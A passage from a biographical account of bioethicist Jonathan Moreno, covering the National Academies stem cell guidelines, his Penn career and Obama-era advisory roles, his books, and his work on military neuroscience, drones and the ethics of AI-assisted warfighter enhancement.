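Advocates of stricter regulation also criticized the guidelines. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Comments on the National Academies Report* welcomed the ban on paying egg donors but asked for a federal licensing agency like Britain's. The center argued that most members of an ESCRO committee would be close to the institution doing the research and would not want to inconvenience their colleagues. It also wanted every woman who provided eggs to have free treatment for any injury and a doctor independent of the research. The guidelines recommended an independent doctor only "whenever it is practicable."

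Smith expected the ESCRO committees to consist of the research's supporters. The two critics had little else in common, but both distrusted this part of the plan. Moreno's committee had some sympathy with them. It praised the British and Canadian agencies and recommended local review plus a national panel because the United States had no such agency. However, the committee's own membership may not have reassured anyone. Five of the ten members were research biologists, and none of the members' National Academies biographies mentions a record of opposing embryo research. The member whom Moreno called a "private citizen" was a trustee of the Arthritis Foundation, a patients' charity.

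### What became of the guidelines

Voluntary rules work best when someone can punish those who ignore them. The Asilomar safeguards held largely because nearly all American biologists depended on federal grants that they could lose. Stem cell researchers had no such grants, but California's agency could use its own grants in a similar way. The committee finished the guidelines ahead of schedule so that the agency could use them as a template before awarding its first grants.

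Five years later, the National Academies (2010) reported that most major US research institutions had adopted the guidelines wholly or in large part and had created ESCRO committees. Connecticut, Massachusetts, New York, Maryland and other states had also drawn on them. The Academies were assessing their own work, but they did report some failures. Several states and institutions had refused to require consent from anonymous egg and sperm donors, and New York had decided to let researchers pay women for eggs.

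A standing committee, on which Moreno served from 2006 to 2009, revised the rules in 2007 and 2008. The committee's membership also drew an objection from the Center for Genetics and Society, whose *Letter to National Academies Regarding Balance on Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* said the members lacked balance in both expertise and viewpoint.

In March 2009 President Obama lifted Bush's restriction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its own guidelines that July, with consent rules much like those of the Academies. The standing committee advised laboratories to follow the NIH rules wherever the two sets of guidelines overlapped. It also recommended keeping the ESCRO committees, particularly for the creation of new lines, which Congress still would not fund. The committee disbanded in 2010. The NIH would fund only research on lines from embryos left over from fertility treatment.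 The Democratic administration's policy on embryos made for research was therefore closer to the assurances Smith remembered than to the Academies' position.

### The Penn chair

Amy Gutmann, a political theorist and the president of the University of Pennsylvania, announced Moreno's appointment at a trustees' meeting in October 2006, and he started the following semester, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Medicine and history all at once* (2006). Accounts therefore date his move to either 2006 or 2007. He came as a Penn Integrates Knowledge professor, under a program Gutmann had started in 2005 to hire scholars to work in more than one of the university's schools. Moreno told the student paper that the combination "just fits what I do like a glove," because he could not write about medicine without writing about its history.

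His David and Lyn Silfen University Professorship included appointments in medical ethics and health policy (in the medical school) and in history and sociology of science (in the School of Arts and Sciences). He was also professor of philosophy by courtesy. He served as interim chair of medical ethics from 2008 or 2009 (his CV gives both dates) until 2011. In 2011 he took over the undergraduate program in science, technology and society after the university denied tenure to its chair, Nathan Ensmenger. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *University appoints Ensmenger replacement* (2011) reported that the program's students had mixed feelings about the change. In 2013 more than 36,000 people registered for his free online course on neuroethics, the study of moral questions raised by brain science. He became professor emeritus in 2024.

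According to Penn Today, the Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, had elected Moreno a member by the time Penn hired him. In 2018 the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities gave him its Lifetime Achievement Award. He also holds an honorary doctorate from Hofstra and a Penn alumni award for teaching beyond the campus. Philadelphia Jewish Film and Media quotes the *American Journal of Bioethics* as calling him "the quietly most interesting bioethicist of our time," though Penn's page omits "quietly" from the quotation.

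### Progressive bioethics and the Obama years

Moreno became more openly political in these years. In 2005 he became a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democratic Party. He directed its Progressive Bioethics Initiative, according to The American Prospect, and edited its magazine, *Science Progress*. The Center was already describing him as its senior fellow when it announced the stem cell guidelines in April 2005, but his biography in the guidelines does not mention the post. Nothing suggests that the post changed the committee's conclusions, though it would have been relevant to critics who suspected the committee of taking sides.

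In the same year he criticized the President's Council on Bioethics, which Bush had created in 2001. The news site BioEdge reports that Moreno thought the council behaved too much like a seminar in moral philosophy. He complained that its members had "the bully pulpit on bioethics" but did not use it.

After the 2008 election, Moreno managed bioethics issues for the transition team's review of the Department of Health and Human Services, which William Corr and Nicole Lurie led, according to KFF Health News' *President-Elect Barack Obama, Congressional Democrats Frame Health Care, Other Proposals as Job-Creation*. His work included reviewing the President's Council, Reynolds (2008) reported in *Moreno to lead bioethics during presidential transition*. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *News Brief* (2008) overstated his role by calling him a co-leader of the whole department's review.

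Obama dissolved the council in June 2009. Three months earlier, ten of its eighteen members had publicly questioned his stem cell policy, and BioEdge's *Obama disbands bioethics council* suggested that this had hastened the council's end. A White House spokesman gave a reason much closer to Moreno's. He said the council had leaned toward philosophical discussion and its successor would offer practical policy options. Moreno's recommendations from his review are not public, so it is hard to say how much he influenced the decision.

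Obama chose Gutmann to chair the successor, the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues. Moreno joined as a senior advisor in 2011, and the commission paid for a fifth of his time until 2014. Gutmann was also president of Moreno's university, Penn, during those years. Penn's biography loosely describes him as a senior staff member of three presidential commissions. He was a full-time analyst for the radiation inquiry, a consultant to Clinton's bioethics commission and a part-time advisor to Obama's, but not an appointed member of any of them.

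Obama's commission is best known for its inquiry into experiments in Guatemala. Between 1946 and 1948, US Public Health Service doctors had deliberately exposed prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients there to syphilis and other sexually transmitted diseases without their consent. Obama ordered the inquiry in November 2010, and the commission reported in September 2011.

Moreno may have contributed to the Guatemala inquiry, but there is no good evidence that he did. His first year as an advisor overlapped with it, and he would have been a natural choice to help because he had done similar archival work in the 1990s. The University of Pennsylvania's *Jonathan D Moreno, Ph.D* lists a talk he gave on the Guatemala experiments in December 2010, but his CV lists no role in the inquiry.

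### *The Body Politic*

In *The Body Politic: The Battle over Science in America* (2011), Moreno argued that control of the new biology had become a distinct political issue that divides both the left and the right. He called this contest "biopolitics," a term Michel Foucault had used in the 1970s for the ways governments manage the life and health of populations.

Much of the book is history. Moreno argues that admirers of the Enlightenment founded the United States, and that Americans have generally trusted science to improve their lives while worrying about where it might lead. He and Hynes had already made this case in the preface to the stem cell guidelines, which ends with Thomas Jefferson's remark that liberty is "the great parent of science and of virtue."

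Moreno then describes the modern camps. Religious conservatives want to protect the embryo. Other conservatives, such as Leon Kass, the first chair of Bush's bioethics council, fear that biotechnology will damage human dignity even when it works as intended. Believers in free markets tend to welcome it. On the left, some worry that companies will exploit egg donors or that genetic selection will deepen inequality. Moreno sides with progressives who want research to go ahead under public oversight, with its benefits widely shared.

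The dispute over his own guidelines fits this account, since a conservative and a group worried about the exploitation of women made the same complaint about ESCRO committees. *Kirkus Reviews* gave the book a starred review and named it one of the best books of 2011.

Its history is less useful as an argument, because the founders' enthusiasm for science does not show whether it is right to destroy an embryo. A conservative could also answer that the founders believed just as firmly in a right to life. Moreno may also have overestimated how long the fight would last. In 2013 he published a *Slate* article headlined "Researchers Put Human Brain Cells in Mice. Why Aren't Conservatives Freaking Out?"

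### The book with Gutmann

Moreno wrote *Everybody Wants to Go to Heaven but Nobody Wants to Die* (2019) with Gutmann, who had been his university's president for more than a decade. The book begins in the 1950s, when doctors still made house calls but often hid a grim diagnosis from the patient. Gutmann and Moreno describe how bioethics helped replace that paternalism with the patient's right to know and to decide, and follow the change through organ transplants, fertility treatment, care of the dying and gene editing.

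The title is an old saying that Gutmann and Moreno apply to American health care as a whole. Americans want everything medicine can offer but avoid debating what it is worth and who should get it. As a result, they pay far more than people in other rich countries, live shorter lives on average and still lack universal insurance. In an op-ed that the University of Pennsylvania publicized, Gutmann and Moreno called the system an "ethical mess." They wanted a more honest public discussion, in keeping with Gutmann's work on deliberative democracy and Moreno's *Deciding Together*.

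The argument is stronger on patients' rights than on cost, because bioethicists did help change how doctors treat patients. High costs are harder to attribute to what Americans want. Gerard Anderson, Uwe Reinhardt and colleagues argued in *It's the Prices, Stupid* (2003) that the United States spends more mainly because it pays higher prices, not because its patients use more care. If they are right, a franker debate about the limits of medicine would leave much of that spending unchanged. It might not bring universal coverage either, since bioethicists had long argued for such coverage without success.

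## Military brain research, AI and the international order, 2006–2026

Moreno published *Mind Wars: Brain Research and National Defense* in 2006, shortly before he left Virginia for Penn. He had noticed that press reports on brain experiments mentioned who funded them only in passing. Nobody was systematically asking what security agencies hoped to gain by funding the experiments, a question he called "the 800-pound gorilla in the neuroscience lab" in an article for the Center for American Progress.

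The ethical and policy questions raised by military and intelligence uses of brain science are now often called neurosecurity. Moreno's own definition, quoted by Gizmodo, is written from the state's point of view and describes neurosecurity as managing the tools of neuroscience to protect a country and its allies. The subject also attracts conspiracy theories. His earlier essay *DARPA on Your Mind* opens by suggesting that fear of Pentagon mind control "is not so far-fetched." By his 2006 interview with Adrienne Burke, *National Security, Neuroscience and Bioethics*, he wanted to dissociate himself from people who believed they were victims of CIA experiments. A professor in Karachi had told him that such patients were everywhere.

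### The technologies in *Mind Wars*

Much of this science is dual-use research, whose results can serve both civilian and military purposes, or both help and harm. In 2012 Moreno published a revised edition of the book and set out the argument in more detail in a journal article with Michael Tennison. *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security* (Tennison and Moreno 2012) points out that technology such as the internet passed from the military to civilians, whereas in neuroscience civilian laboratories are ahead and the military adapts their work. In fiscal 2011, DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, had about $240 million for cognitive neuroscience, and the Army, Navy and Air Force together had another $113 million.

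Brain–computer interfaces are the clearest case of military uses building on a medical use that is hard to object to. Sensors on the scalp or in the brain record electrical signals, and a computer translates them into commands for a device. In one trial, a paralyzed patient could still move a cursor 1,000 days after surgeons implanted the electrodes. DARPA wanted to use the same kind of decoding in binoculars that would detect a soldier's unconscious response to danger and turn it into a warning. Researchers also imagined helmets that would detect a lapse in the wearer's brain function and correct it with magnetic pulses.

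The risk of coercion is greater in the military than in civilian life. American soldiers must accept medical treatment that makes them fit for duty, and according to Tennison and Moreno, the government has tended to defer to commanders even on unproven treatments. Two American pilots who accidentally killed four Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan had been taking amphetamines, the "go pills" that the military used against fatigue on long missions.

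Other drugs might change how soldiers feel about what they do. Early studies suggested that propranolol, a beta blocker used for heart conditions, could reduce post-traumatic stress if patients took it soon after a traumatic event. Moreno told Burke that it might be plausible to give such a drug before combat, and asked, "do we want an army of guilt-free soldiers?" The drug might spare veterans years of distress, but the same effect might also remove a restraint on killing.

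His third example was interrogation. The brain releases certain chemicals when people trust each other, and Moreno wondered whether interrogators at Guantanamo might one day give a detainee one of these chemicals instead of waterboarding him. Some would welcome that if it saved lives, but police at home might then want the drug too. Tennison and Moreno add that using the hormone oxytocin to break down a suspect's defenses might violate the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemicals that cause "temporary incapacitation." They also found little evidence that oxytocin works as a truth serum. Several companies were already selling brain scans for lie detection, but many scientists dispute their validity. Like the polygraph, the scans only measure something that tends to accompany lying.

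Much of this debate therefore concerned devices and drugs that might never work. Tennison and Moreno thought this uncertainty was itself dangerous, because armies want whatever looks promising now and may use it before anyone has tested it properly.

### Engagement or refusal

Moreno has never thought universities should cut their ties with the military. He told Burke that he favored "continued and even increased funding for DARPA," since a government that could not give grants to university scientists would do the same research on its own and in secret. Tennison and Moreno repeated this argument and added that a world without military neuroscience is unlikely because dual-use findings are so common. They wanted scientists to think about military uses early and help write the rules. Their model was the nuclear physicists who campaigned for the test-ban treaties of the 1960s.

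In 2008 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* held an online roundtable on the security impact of neuroscience. It followed an essay by Jonathan Huang and Margaret Kosal, which Georgia Tech announced in *INTA PhD student and Assistant Professor have essay published* (2008). The discussion was mostly about how to understand and control the research, rather than whether to refuse it. In *Cognitive science research calls for new security initiatives*, Kosal (2008) addressed the problem of distinguishing offensive from defensive research.

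Christopher Green (2008) came to the roundtable believing that no international regime run by governments could keep pace with the science, and left thinking that professional and commercial bodies could. But he also reported that courts in several countries had jailed people using brain evidence with little scientific basis, and that hospitals were prescribing unproven neurological treatments, both of which are failures of the professions he proposed to rely on.

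A National Academies report on cognitive neuroscience, prepared for the Defense Intelligence Agency with Moreno's participation, raised the possibility that people from different cultures process information differently. In a later post, Moreno (2008) wrote that security officials would want to know whether they do, but that learning to live among another people might be more efficient than interpreting them through neuroscience. Andreas Roepstorff and Sita Kotnis (2008), in *Neurosecurity, a question of technology or cosmology?*, agreed, and also thought that new devices mattered less than the growing habit of equating people with their brains. An army may treat a soldier or an enemy differently if it regards him as an assembly of neurons rather than a moral person.

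In 2010 Curtis Bell, a retired neuroscientist at Oregon Health and Science University, asked colleagues to sign a pledge. According to Marcy Darnovsky's *Socially Responsible Science* (2010), signers would learn which uses of neuroscience might violate international law or basic human rights, and would "refuse to knowingly participate" in work on them. The essay *Neuroscience and war*, though sympathetic, argues that such statements will have little impact unless scientists organize to withhold their labor.

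Moreno responded to the general idea of a pledge in *Military Mind Wars* (2012), an essay for The Scientist. He wrote that researchers do not always know who is paying them. In the 1950s the CIA set up a front, the Society for the Study of Human Ecology, which funded "brainwashing" experiments by scientists who did not know the agency was behind it. Other researchers would see work for a security agency as patriotic, or as good for their careers. A scientist who worried about every unpredictable use might have to refuse all funding from some government agencies.

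These points count against a promise to avoid anything that might interest the security agencies, which is how Moreno described the proposal. They are weaker against Bell's version, which covered only knowing participation in illegal or abusive uses, so a scientist deceived by a CIA front would not have broken it. The CIA example also weakens Moreno's main argument. Those experiments involved outside researchers and were still secret, so although contact between universities and the military makes openness possible, someone still has to insist on it.

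Moreno did think scientists could have "no reasonable objection" to one project, the creation of international conventions limiting the use of neuroscience in conflict. Existing treaties covered some drugs, but not the combination of neuroscience with drones and cyberwarfare. He admitted that binding agreements can take decades, which had been Green's reason for seeking other approaches, and concluded that states should start at once.

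### From drones to AI

Moreno came to AI through drones. His 2012 *Wall Street Journal* article, *Robot Soldiers Will Be a Reality—and a Threat*, described pilots thousands of miles from the battlefield who had to manage vast amounts of data and video. The Air Force was trying to reduce their stress with more rest and new shifts. Another possibility was to remove people from the decision altogether, and Moreno thought emerging brain science might lead to that.

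In 2018 Google gave up its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone images with AI, after its employees objected. Moreno (2018), in *AI Ethics*, urged Silicon Valley to stay involved and proposed two principles. The first, proximity, is the known role a person's work would play in causing death or injury. The closer the work is to the harm, the more reason an engineer has to ask who will command the weapon and how the laws of war will apply. Moreno wrote that engineers should also consider what harm might follow if they did not do the work. The second, engagement, requires engineers to consider the consequences of staying away. If they do not insist on safeguards, someone else will design them, perhaps badly.

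The principles help an engineer decide which questions to ask, but give little guidance on when the answers are bad enough to quit. Moreno wrote that the Pentagon was creating its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, whose remit included ethics and AI safety, partly because it feared losing access to Silicon Valley's technology. This suggests that engineers probably have more influence if they might leave. Moreno also acknowledged that an ethicist in the room, like himself, could "inadvertently play a sanitizing 'witness' role."

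From 2019 to 2023 Moreno was an investigator on a $1.1 million project on AI and warfighters, which the Defense Department funded through Minerva, its program for university social science. During that period he also wrote with five colleagues about human performance enhancement, the use of drugs, devices or software to raise a healthy person's abilities. *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* (Moreno, Gross and colleagues, 2022) examines how anyone could ethically test an enhancement before an army uses it. Moreno and his colleagues called the article a "prequel" to the usual debate about whether an army should use an enhancement that already exists.

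AI matters here because it can interpret brain signals and respond to them. A closed-loop headset records the wearer's brain activity, and software uses the recording to adjust the headset's stimulation. Navy SEALs had reportedly tried a commercial stimulation headset, without AI, at five sites. The 2022 article argues that a device that alters thinking may be equivalent to an invasive one even if it only touches the skin. Ethics reviewers would miss this if they judged the risk by whether a subject needed surgery.

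The choice of subjects is a further problem. Moreno and colleagues discuss a 2009 National Academies report on neuroscience for the Army, which said that results from undergraduates or patients were unlikely to apply to soldiers and suggested athletes as a better substitute. The report included a section on genetic screening but otherwise assumed that researchers would follow federal rules. But if only soldiers can show whether a device works for soldiers, the research needs the people least free to refuse. Moreno and his colleagues wanted researchers to weigh military necessity, the medical and military benefits and drawbacks, and the special status of soldiers as subjects. Claims of necessity need careful limits, since the planners of the nuclear-powered aircraft had also argued that only experiments on people could answer their question.

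Moreno's work on AI is mainly about soldiers and weapons. He has not focused on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The 2022 article mentions the dispute over whether a "superintelligence" might threaten civilization, but sets it aside as irrelevant to brain interfaces. In passing, it expresses doubt that AI could reach its most ambitious milestones without the tacit judgment people use in social life, and it describes the AI of the day as narrow systems trained for particular tasks. That description is now out of date, because general-purpose models can carry out long and varied tasks on their own. The question of whether a superintelligence might threaten civilization has also become harder to separate from military planning.

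The article is more useful on human control. Pentagon officials often spoke of collaboration between people and machines, and their directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Moreno and his colleagues noted that such collaboration does not always mean absolute human control.

### The horizon scan

Moreno also co-wrote *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025) with 29 others. A horizon scan is a structured attempt to spot problems before they arise. The organizers asked 33 participants from eight countries to suggest specific ethical issues in the military use of AI to enhance people, then merged duplicates, which left 62 issues. Each participant privately gave every issue a different score from 0 to 1,000 for its plausibility, novelty and impact. The organizers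 then measured each score's distance from that participant's average, so that generous and harsh scorers would count equally.

Twenty of the participants met in Boston in June 2022 for a two-day workshop on the 12 highest-scoring issues. (The article's introduction gives a shortlist of 20 issues, but its description of the method gives 12.) For each issue, at least two people acted as "cynics" and researched someone else's proposal in depth. The participants discussed the list, agreed on its final form and scored it again in secret. The organizers kept the scores anonymous so that group pressure would not distort them, a danger Moreno had examined in *Deciding Together*.

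Hereth and colleagues grouped the final 12 by when they would matter most, without ranking them. Three were expected to matter most within five years: AI that helps commanders decide, training for the people who use it, and the effect of brain-controlled artificial limbs on a person's identity. Training is needed because an officer told there is a "59% chance of attack" still has to know whether that is enough to justify lethal force.

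Five more belonged to the following five years: the use of AI to select recruits, AI in war games, the protection of civilians when software identifies targets, consent to enhancement, and enhancement before and after deployment. On consent, the participants worried that soldiers might be pressured to accept enhancement without being ordered to. A soldier who declines an implant might lose a promotion or seem disloyal to the unit. A soldier who refuses a drug that prevents trauma might later find the veterans' health service less willing to treat their trauma. The written consent required by Wilson's 1953 memorandum would do little to protect soldiers from either kind of pressure.

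The last four were more than ten years away. Three were brain implants that an enemy could hack, perhaps thousands at once; networks of linked brains in which nobody could say who had made a decision; and the use of AI and brain monitoring to predict and influence an adversary's thinking. The fourth concerned soldiers who have lived for years with an extra sense, such as the ability to detect electric fields, and must give it up on discharge. The participants asked what the military owes these soldiers, since losing the sense might feel like acquiring a disability.

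Most participants arrived assuming that a person would always make the final decision. Some changed their minds during the workshop, at least for uses such as logistics, where a machine might decide better and no direct moral problem was obvious. They also saw that human enhancement becomes irrelevant where AI replaces a person completely.

The list is more useful as a set of questions than as a forecast. Of the 33 participants, 26 came from the humanities and social sciences, and the workshop took place months before ChatGPT's release. The article appeared in December 2025, when much of the first five-year period had passed.

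### *Absolutely Essential*

In *Absolutely Essential: Bioethics and the Rules-Based International Order* (2024), Moreno argued that bioethics depends on the treaties, institutions and norms that states built after 1945 to govern their conduct. His earlier subjects give the thesis some support, since the Nuremberg Code came from a war crimes trial and the Declaration of Helsinki from an international medical association founded in the year of the trial's judgment. Moreno had worked in one such institution as the US member of UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee.

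The history of American research also suggests an objection, that a country's own press, courts and legislature may matter more than the international order. US officials knew the Nuremberg Code and did little to enforce it, and American doctors were infecting people in Guatemala during the Nuremberg trial. Practice in the United States changed mainly after scandals at home, such as Tuskegee. Moreno himself had concluded in 2005 that bioethics was mainly American in origin.

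The thesis still holds in a narrower form despite this objection. A country can protect its patients with its own laws, but it cannot by itself set limits for foreign laboratories or rival armies. The neuroscience conventions Moreno called for in 2012 would need the kind of cooperation between states whose decline worries him.

He has since applied a similar argument to AI. He was scheduled to give a talk on April 30, 2026, in which, according to the University of Miami's announcement, *What is "Trustworthy AI" and Why Does It Matter?* (2026), he would review AI's limits and potential and explain why "the current global environment presents obstacles" to trustworthy AI. This puts part of the problem outside the laboratory, since making a system more reliable does not make rival governments agree on how to use it.

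### Current work

Moreno, an emeritus professor, is an adjunct at the Berman Institute of Bioethics at Johns Hopkins and a fellow of the Hastings Center. He sits on the National Academies' Committee on Human Rights and is a senior advisor to the Center for Health, Ethics and Society at the University of Hamburg.

According to the University of Pennsylvania, Moreno also advises companies as a member of the Bayer Bioethics Council and Fujifilm's bioethics advisory committee for the life sciences. This work follows the policy of engagement he recommended to Google's engineers and carries the same risk that an advisor lends respectability to decisions he cannot control. Edward Elgar will publish *Understanding Bioethics* in 2027.
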